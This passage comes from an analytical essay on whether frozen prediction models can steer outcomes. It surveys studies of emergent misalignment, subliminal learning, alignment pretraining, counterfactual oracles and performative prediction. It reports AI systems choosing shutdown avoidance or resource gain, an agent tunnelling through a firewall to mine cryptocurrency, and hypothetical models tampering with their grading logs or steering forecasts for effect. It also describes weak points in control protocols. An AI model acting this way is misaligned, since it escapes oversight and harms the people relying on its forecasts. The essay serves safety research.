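Fish and poison had always appeared together in training, so the model associated bad behaviour with the sea. A second experiment mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The share was 22.3% when the questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code.

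A cue can trigger misaligned answers even if it never appeared in training. In some experiments, the training prompts explicitly asked for the bad behaviour, so that the model would learn to show it only on request. This worked for ordinary questions, but new instructions similar in form to the original request could still bring out misaligned answers, even when the instructions meant the opposite.

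In late 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called weird generalization. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names from an 1838 book that have since gone out of use. The model then wrote like someone from the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open models. It probably again depends on pre-training, because old names occur mostly in old writing, and a 19th-century author is a single explanation for all the examples.

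Clarke and colleagues found that the surrounding examples also matter. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on old bird names for a user called Michael. On general questions from Michael, only 8.1% of its answers had a 19th-century style. When the training data also included modern bird names for other users, the share rose to 71.9%, while answers to other users rarely had that style. The researchers suggest that the contrast led the model to associate the old style with Michael instead of with questions about birds. The examples with old names were the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted the difference from those examples alone.

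For the bank model, the newspaper's name or a note about publication could be a cue of this kind. But a cue only brings out something that training has already made available. To cause the run, the cue would have to bring out a tendency to choose forecasts for their effects.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model could pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved wolves and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs without showing it the instruction about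 wolves.

They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning, 50.4% did when the conversation opened with the same standard message as in training, compared with 19.9% when the opening message called the model ChatGPT and 12.9% when there was no opening message.

The instruction had slightly changed which numbers the teacher wrote. The student started from the same weights as the teacher, and training it to reproduce those numbers also made it favour wolves. Nief and colleagues traced much of this effect to a single word. They had fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In tests with other animals, switching off the addition at the word "Qwen" in the opening message removed most of the effect. A person who checked the number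 lists would have found nothing about animals, even though training on those lists caused the preference.

Subliminal learning is fragile. It was strongest when the addition was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student also had to start with the same weights. Developers usually train all the weights of a new base model, starting from random values, so text by older models is unlikely to affect it in this way.

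### Text about AI in the training data

The experiments so far mostly used assistants. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) instead describes base models trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models differed in what their training text contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

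The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it questions that each described a situation and two possible actions. The misaligned action typically helped the AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or preserve its goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back another 1,503 questions to test whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

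| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training only improved these models' predictions of stored text, so no training example rewarded them for choosing well or badly. Yet the text changed their choices. A model that has learned to predict thousands of stories in which an AI accepts being shut down will predict that the next AI does too. When the prompt casts the model as that AI, the model makes the choice it predicts the AI would make. The simulator account would explain the result this way, attributing the behaviour to the character the model is predicting.

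The evidence is stronger for good examples than for bad ones. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made no difference in situations they did not cover. In situations they did cover, misaligned choices rose only from 45% to 51%, and guessing between two options would give 50%. (A model with firm but mixed preferences could also score 50%.) The researchers did only one training run for each kind of text, so chance variation between runs may explain part of the smaller effects. Once all four models had received the same assistant training, the one with extra documents about bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. So the amount of bad behaviour in the text does not by itself determine how a model behaves.

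The effect of the good examples lasted through assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pre-trained with those examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But this kind of pre-training did not protect models from emergent misalignment after later fine-tuning on narrow bad data.

### What follows for a model trained only to predict

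Each of these behaviours had a causal path from training. The results support the view that unrewarded behaviour needs a cause, and they give no evidence that events after deployment can affect a frozen model. They also show that a model can do things that training never rewarded. Before 2025, few people would have suspected a path from training on insecure code to praising Nazis. Nobody can yet name a path by which a predictor would come to cause a bank run, but given that precedent, this is weak evidence of safety.

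The experiments provide less evidence about the strong conclusion, that a predictor will not steer the world towards a goal. CoinRun provides the clearest case of sustained goal pursuit, but its agents were rewarded for reaching something, so training had selected for pursuing a goal and left open only which one. The language models mostly gave objectionable answers to single questions, and few of the tests could show whether they would keep working towards an outcome when someone got in the way.

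More dramatic cases involve AI agents that act through tools. LawZero describes a December 2025 preprint in which Alibaba researchers reported that one of their agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Such agents have usually had reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so the incident is weak evidence about a model trained only to predict.

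Supervised fine-tuning is relevant because it uses the same kind of training signal as a predictor's training. The insecure-code, bird-name and number-list experiments show that fitting a fixed record can change behaviour well beyond that record. However, they started from assistants whose earlier training had gone beyond prediction and had given them a persona to alter. Zhang and colleagues mention a report of emergent misalignment in a pre-trained model, which suggests that the effect may not need that earlier training. Apart from that model, the base models of Tice and colleagues are the closest case to a pure predictor, but the experiment measured which option they chose, not whether they would choose a forecast because of the effect it would have.

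### Testing a frozen predictor directly

Two earlier experiments come close to a direct test. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced small tests of whether a learning system improves its score by changing its own future data. It also simulated content recommenders. When population-based training repeatedly selected among versions of the recommender, users' interests changed sooner, faster and by more. But those systems learned while in use and were selected based on how they performed there.

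Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, names generalisation from purely historical data as one way a predictor might come to steer outcomes. In a simulated world, Hudson's models predicted the result of each of eight possible actions, and a decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. When training included the effect of the predictions on that choice, the models learned to distort them so that the decision-maker picked actions with easily predicted results. Removing that part of the gradient, which Hudson compares to training only on history, reduced the distortion. However, the distorted predictions were inaccurate, so training on history would penalise them. It would not penalise a habit that left accuracy on the historical data unchanged.

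A direct test would ask whether training on history can create such a habit in the first place. The bank example suggests how to do it:

1. Simulate records from several towns whose depositors respond differently to published forecasts. Include forecasts by other newspapers and what followed, but none by the model being trained.
2. Train many models on these records from different random starting weights. Decide in advance which saved version to keep, so that nobody selects a model for what its forecasts bring about.
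3. Freeze the models. Give each one the same balance sheet with a note that nobody will read its forecast, and then with a note that the newspaper will print it.
4. Repeat this for each town and see whether the forecast moves to whichever value would score best there.

Suppose that in the first town a forecast of 50% or more causes a run, as before. The same is true in the second town, but there a forecast of 1% or less calms depositors so much that only 0.1% of the banks fail. A model that chooses forecasts for their effect on its score would forecast 99% in the first town, for an expected loss of 0.056, and 0.1% in the second, for an expected loss of 0.008. A consequence-blind model would forecast 5% in both. A model that had only learned to associate publication with alarm would give a high forecast in both, so the second town's forecast distinguishes it from a model that chooses forecasts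 for their effect.

The test needs no real depositors, because a frozen model responds only to its input. The note about publication is the difficult part. If the records never contain anything like it, the model may treat it as noise. If they contain many such notes alongside forecasts chosen for their effects, the model may be predicting a manipulative forecaster. Researchers could train one group of models with text about such forecasters and another without it. Steering that appeared only in the first group would have an origin like the one Tice and colleagues found. The test also needs a control group that the researchers have deliberately trained to steer, to confirm that it can detect steering.

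The random walk from Bengio and colleagues could serve as a second test. They warn that their invariance condition is hard to check from a model's outputs alone, because the tester must first find a suitable symmetry. In the random walk the symmetry is known, and any forecast between 25% and 75% would be accurate. A model optimising its score on each step would forecast 25% or 75%, where the expected loss is 0.56, compared with 0.69 at 50%. A model steering the marker to a particular place would vary its forecasts with the marker's position. To rule out an accidental bias, researchers could change the starting point and see whether the marker still ended up in the same place.

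If 300 independently trained models all passed, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such models would steer. This result would apply only to models of that size and training, so the test would have to be repeated as models became better at planning and learned more about their own situation. A single model that reliably followed the best-scoring forecast from town to town would be more informative, because it would show that training on a fixed record can produce a predictor that steers. The researchers could then search its weights and training data to find out how the steering arose.

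## How arrangements made after training can reach the model

After the bank model is frozen, the newspaper can still withhold some forecasts, describe the readers in the model's input, and record what happens to the banks for later use. People who design safeguards for predictors disagree about how much such a deployment protocol can achieve if nobody planned it before training.

### What a protocol can do to a frozen model

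Suppose the newspaper freezes the model, then announces a reward for accurate published forecasts and later a penalty for any forecast that starts a bank run. Neither announcement changes the weights, so a reward or safety rule devised after training can't corrupt the frozen model or teach it anything. If training left the model with a tendency to print 99% when people are reading, it keeps that tendency under the new rule.

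The newspaper can still filter the model's output. If the newspaper refuses to print any forecast of 50% or more, depositors never flee, whatever the model does. But this would also suppress a true warning about a bank that was going to fail anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a stricter limit, a "low-bandwidth" oracle that may only choose from a short list of answers people have judged safe. They warn against combining such oracles, because two that each choose from 32 safe answers can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous.

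Some filters make things worse. Suppose the frozen model's output is partly random, and one forecast in twenty is 99%. An editor asks for 20 forecasts and prints the one that should score best after publication. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them is 99%, in which case the editor will print it. The model's weights haven't changed, but the newspaper and the model together now choose forecasts for their effects.

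A protocol can also affect the model through its input. For example, the consequence-aware bank model, which outputs whichever forecast has the lowest expected loss, might receive a note that the newspaper will hide a random share of its forecasts and print the rest. A high forecast would then cause a run only if the newspaper printed it.

| Share of forecasts hidden | Best high forecast | Its expected loss | Expected loss of a 5% forecast | Model's choice |
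|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.056 | 0.199 | 99% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.096 | 0.199 | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.334 | 0.199 | 5% |

The model switches to 5% once the hidden share exceeds about 4.3%. So a rule made after training can prevent the run, but only because this model already compares expected losses and treats the note as true. A model that pursued bank failures for their own sake would act as before. A base model's response would depend on what it had read about AI systems in such situations.

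### Training on answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle makes hiding part of training. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the oracle gives its answer first, and a random draw then decides what happens to it. Usually the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever reads that answer, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores it. The reward is

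R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)², and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers can earn anything, and an answer that nobody reads can't affect the outcome. The best answer is therefore the average outcome given an erasure,

o = E(F | E).

For the bank, F is 1 if it fails and 0 if it survives, so the oracle answers 5%.

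Armstrong later adapted the design to a predictor that has no reward. After an erasure, the predictor's input includes a marker, and its task is always to predict what would follow that marker. Operators can also ask for a forecast without the marker and compare the two. If the bank model gave 5% with the marker and 99% without it, the difference would be a sign that publishing a forecast could change the outcome.

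Wei Dai restated the idea in machine learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). On Dai's reading, an erasure means that the developers have selected a case for training. The model keeps learning while in use, but only from a random sample of its answers. People keep those answers hidden until the outcome is known, and a simple program then measures each answer's error.

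This adds information missing from the old bank records, which contain no note that the newspaper will print the forecast. Under Dai's scheme, every input can carry such a note because the draw comes after the model has answered. A model that forecasts 98% when it sees the note will also do so in the hidden cases. Only 5% of those banks fail, so its average loss on them is about 3.75, compared with 0.199 for a forecast of 5%, and gradient descent pushes the forecast down towards 5%.

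If the newspaper hid the same answers but left the model frozen, its logs would contain the same bad forecasts, and the model would keep making them. Hiding answers changes the weights only if it affects training. Hudson and Treutlein point out that training on hidden answers could therefore produce a different model from training on historical data, even though readers don't influence the outcomes in either case.

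Dai quotes Christiano's argument that the scheme should work as long as the model can't predict the draw. The cases it trains on then can't differ noticeably from the cases people use, so a model that behaves well in training must also behave well in use. This argument covers typical behaviour, but a model could steer only once, on a question of great importance. If the newspaper hides 1% of forecasts, there is a 99% chance that people will read that answer before training can correct anything.

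The scheme is also slow. Hiding 1% of 10,000 forecasts gives 100 training cases, about five of them failures, and readers go without those 100 forecasts. In *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, an online discussion from 2019, one participant worried that a learner might learn the wrong lesson from the zero reward for published answers. Dai suggested not updating the learner on those answers. The same participant thought this was little more than training a model and then freezing it. Dai replied that a frozen model's training data become less relevant over time and may contain patterns that don't hold in use, whereas hidden answers keep supplying current cases.

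### How influence leaks back in

The design relies on hidden answers having no influence, but people can undermine this through ordinary use of an oracle. An editor who gets no forecast for a bank will probably ask again. If the model gives a 99% chance of failure both times, the newspaper prints the second answer 99% of the time and the bank nearly always fails. When the automated system scores the hidden first answer, the bank has failed about 98% of the time, so training keeps the forecast near 98% instead of pushing it down to 5%.

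Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the two oracles' answers, people want to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the average outcome F when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle is trained to give E(F | E₁), which includes cases where people read the second answer. Hudson and Treutlein doubt that operators would follow the rule, because operators will want all their questions answered and can rephrase them. Answers to different questions may also be logically connected, so a published answer can reveal much of a hidden one.

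Other people's oracles cause the same problem. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups each training a counterfactual oracle with their own random draws. Every oracle would then learn from outcomes that the others' published answers had affected. If three newspapers each hid 1% of their forecasts, only one in 10,000 of the first newspaper's training cases would involve a bank that neither of the others had published a forecast about. The commenter proposed that everyone use the same random draws, so that all the forecasts about a bank would be hidden together. That would require competitors to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee only for a single predictor.

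The grader is another weak point. In response to Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical system calculates the loss, and nothing prevents the oracle's output from affecting that system. Dai had assumed that a program that only measures a distance would be too simple to hack, but came to see a harder problem. If one bank model aimed to be close to the true outcome and another aimed for a low number in the grading log, they would give identical answers until the second found a way to alter the log. Even the first might try to make the outcome match its forecast. Dai concluded that training would have to produce a model that tries to be accurate while ignoring any influence it has on the outcome, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

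Another participant replied that gradient descent doesn't optimise for tampering, so this is one of several worries about inner objectives. That seems right, because each of these scenarios starts with a model that already has an aim. But gradient descent wouldn't train away successful tampering either, because a logged loss of zero leaves nothing to correct.

### Is the hidden answer the one people want?

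Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast for a company, its profit was a fixed number. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw the forecasts, but its error on published forecasts never went to zero. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the network forecasts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once that forecast is published. The forecast that would come true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

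Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the whole approach because of this mismatch. People ask a question to read the answer and act on it, so a forecast that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world. Heitzig accepts that answers will have influence, but he sees a danger in letting a system choose among several self-confirming answers, because a capable system could learn to use that choice.

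His proposal is to remove the choice. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a rule laid down in advance determines which set. A set qualifies if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result when readers act on it or on any part of it, and the oracle must report the smallest set that qualifies. It can be built up in steps:

1. Start with the chance of failure if the oracle says nothing.
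2. Work out what would happen if readers acted on each possible part of the set so far.
3. Add the results to the set, and repeat until nothing new appears.

In the bank example, suppose depositors respond to the highest figure in the set. Without an answer from the oracle, 5% of banks fail. If the newspaper prints 5%, the failure rate is still 5%, so the process stops there and the oracle reports 5%. Heitzig also gives a variant that must report every self-confirming forecast, which here would be both 5% and 99%. That is more informative about the danger, but depositors would then respond to the 99% and start the run.

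The rule can be applied to a frozen model because it determines which answer to report and needs no further training. It removes the model's choice among honest answers, but it relies on the model's estimates of what would follow each possible answer. A model could still steer the result by distorting those estimates.

### Retraining on outcomes that forecasts have changed

A newspaper that finds its forecasts out of date will want to retrain the model on recent outcomes. Its published forecasts have influenced those outcomes, so retraining lets the effects of the forecasts change the model's weights. In the company experiment, a network retrained on published results would raise its forecast from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.9, and eventually to 10.5.

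Armstrong simulated what different learners do in such a world. At each step a learner predicts a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome is random but depends on the prediction. Two predictions, −2 and 4, match the average outcome they produce. The expected squared error is 1 at −2 and 16 at 4, where outcomes vary much more. A narrow "cheat" near 2.5, which represents hacking the system or tricking its users, gives zero error.

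| How the learner chose its prediction | Where it settled | Expected squared error when published |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Best of 11 whole numbers, after trying each | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Best of 101 values, after trying each | 2.5, the cheat | 0 |
| Average of outcomes after hidden predictions only | 1 | 2 |

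The first learner, which Armstrong ran 1,000 times for 10,000 steps each, resembles ordinary retraining in that it fits the record and ignores its own influence. When the prediction is between −2 and 4, outcomes are on average higher than predicted, so the learner's average rises to 4. Below −2, outcomes are on average lower than predicted, so its average falls to the limit of −5. The starting prediction was random, and 30% of the range lies below −2, which almost exactly explains the split between runs. The learner's error was lower early on than after it had settled, so it was plainly not steering towards easy predictions, and retraining led it to a bad result without any goal.

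Retraining can also confirm patterns that don't exist. In another of Armstrong's examples, outcomes depend only on the prediction, and predictions of about 0.71 and −0.71 both tend to confirm themselves. If the first few outcomes happen to be positive at even hours and negative at odd hours, a predictor may conclude that the hour matters. It then predicts 0.71 at even hours and −0.71 at odd hours, and the outcomes match. Similarly, a model that predicts bank failures could learn that banks with blue logos fail, and its predictions would come true because depositors would react to them by withdrawing their money.

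Armstrong at first thought retraining was unlikely to produce elaborate manipulation, such as a message that persuades readers to make it come true. He reasoned that a nearly right message usually has no such effect, so small improvements would not lead to one that does. A commenter objected that a more capable system might generalise to such a message without first finding it by chance. Armstrong later withdrew the claim because he had come to think there were more gradual routes to manipulation.

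### Stable and optimal forecasts

Researchers outside AI safety study the same loop under the name "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. The paper introduced the distinction between a stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, and an optimal one, which has the lowest loss when its own effects on the data are included.

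One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the forecast for heads is 50% + θ and the actual chance of heads is 50% + μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the coin responds. Under squared error, the two solutions are

stable θ = μ / (1 − ε), optimal θ = μ / (1 − 2ε).

With μ = 10% and ε = 0.2, a model trained before anyone published forecasts gives heads a 60% chance. Publishing this forecast raises the chance to 62%. Repeated retraining moves the forecast to 62%, then to 62.4%, and it settles at 62.5%, which matches the actual chance of heads. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 66.7%, although heads then comes up only 63.3% of the time. Its error is 0.2333, compared with 0.2344 for the 62.5% forecast, because the more biased coin is easier to predict. Retraining never reaches this forecast because it leaves out the second term of the gradient.

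Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well enough behaved and the data change only slightly when the model changes. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Depositors who panic when the forecast reaches 50% violate the second condition, because a tiny change in the forecast can raise the failure rate from 5% to 99%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* confirms that stable models can in general be far from optimal. That gap is good news for someone worried about steering, as long as developers don't try to close it.

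Checking accuracy won't reveal the loop. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape their data and whose forecasts no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes. A local trial can also mislead. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues study models that developers retrain on a sample of users and then release to everyone. In the worst case, the people in the sample make the forecasts come true while the wider population does the opposite. A newspaper that tried its model in one town might see every forecast confirmed and then find that depositors elsewhere responded quite differently. Rodemann and colleagues also find that the more a forecaster's predictions change a population, the less reliably it can learn about that population.

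Recording the intervention is one partial remedy. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the lender could include the interest rate in the model's input, so that the model learns the risk of default at each rate. Likewise, the newspaper could include each published forecast in its retraining data, so that the model wouldn't need to infer a theory about logos. Someone would still have to decide which forecast to publish.

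### Choosing versions by live results

Developers can also let deployment affect the weights without calculating gradients. Suppose they train 20 bank models on the old records from different random starting weights. All 20 forecast 5% on those records, but one switches to 99% when the input indicates that the newspaper will print the forecast. If the developers choose a model by its score on the old records, all 20 tie, and the one that switches has a 1 in 20 chance of being chosen.

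Suppose the developers instead run a live trial, in which the newspaper prints each model's forecasts for a different 100 banks, and keep the model with the lowest average loss. The 19 ordinary models each have an expected loss of 0.199, and the odd one has an expected loss of 0.056. The odd model wins about 79% of the time, and would almost certainly win if each model had 1,000 banks. During the trial, about 99 of the odd model's 100 banks fail, compared with about five for each ordinary model.

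The trial selected a set of weights based on the effects of its forecasts, although no model needed to have a goal and none learned during the trial. Such selection creates the path that is missing according to the causal argument, which is why Bengio and colleagues prohibit it.

A single round of selection can only pick from the models already in the pool. If each training run has a one in a million chance of producing such a model, a pool of 20 has about a 20 in a million chance of containing one, and even a perfect trial can't raise that chance. Repeated rounds are more powerful because developers can copy the winners, vary them and select again, so a slight tendency to steer can grow from round to round.

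In a comment on Dai's post, a researcher called Ofer showed that such selection can be hard to spot. Ofer described a learning rule that uses only one episode at a time. If the model achieves the episode's goal, it stays the same; if it fails, the rule replaces all its weights with random ones. The rule never takes later episodes into account, yet a model that makes later episodes easier will last longer. Suppose that 99 of every 100 random draws give a model that fails once in 20 episodes, and the other gives a model that also influences the world so that it fails only once in 1,000. The first kind lasts 20 episodes on average and the second 1,000, so in the long run the second kind will be in place about a third of the time.

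Ofer offered this as a reason to expect ordinary training to produce models that care about future episodes, then withdrew it for gradient descent, which penalises a model for doing worse now in order to do better later. Ofer still thought it applied to evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary whatever survives. Another participant suggested testing any learning procedure by asking whether it is more likely to produce a model if that model takes actions that lead to high rewards later. The answer is clearly yes for Ofer's rule.

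*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, tested the difference experimentally. The simplest task was to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and reduces it by 1 at the next.

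Models trained by gradient descent did not use this opportunity and guessed zero. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to guess above 0.5. The researchers describe the incentive as present in both cases, but hidden by ordinary training and revealed by selection.

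Selection also made users' interests drift faster in the simulated content recommender, but only when the model's accuracy was above 60%. Weaker models caused less drift with selection than without it. This is a toy environment, but the result suggests that a protocol that looks harmless with a weak model may not be harmless with a better one.

Selection was not the only cause. In another task, an agent played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point on the next turn. The agent learned through Q-learning, set to ignore future rewards, so it should have learned never to cooperate. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous turn, so cooperation coincided with good scores, and Q-learning credited the current move with points the previous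 one had earned. The agent was learning from live results, whereas a model trained on stored records has no previous moves that could mislead it in this way.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the models through different copies of the environment, so that one model's investment benefits the next model there. In the simple tasks, this brought the behaviour close to its level without selection, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent. Rotation did not work well in the recommender. Choosing versions on stored data is more dependable, provided that developers do not choose again when a version performs badly in use.

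### The routes and how to close them

The drawback of closing every route is that the model's knowledge then ends with its last stored record. The table shows what each route can change and what closing it would require.

| Route from deployment | What it can change | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the input about readers or rewards | The present output | Fix the format of the input and leave such notes out |
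| The model's earlier forecasts in its input | Later outputs, which may drift towards a self-confirming value | Keep published forecasts out of the input |
| Choosing among several outputs | Which output takes effect | Apply a rule fixed in advance that ignores how each output would score once published |
| Training on hidden answers | The weights, which move towards forecasts for unread answers | Keep this route free of influence: draw at random after the answer, never ask again, coordinate with other oracles and protect the grader |
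| Retraining on outcomes of published forecasts | The weights, which move towards stable forecasts and may pick up false patterns | Use only outcomes that no forecast affected; recording each published forecast as an input is a partial remedy |
| Choosing among versions by live results | Which weights survive, with an advantage for those that steer | Choose on stored data, by a rule fixed before the trial |
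| Repeated rounds of copying, varying and selecting | The weights, where a slight tendency to steer can build up | Keep live results out of every round |
| Text about deployed models in later training data | The weights of the next model | Filter that text or label its source |
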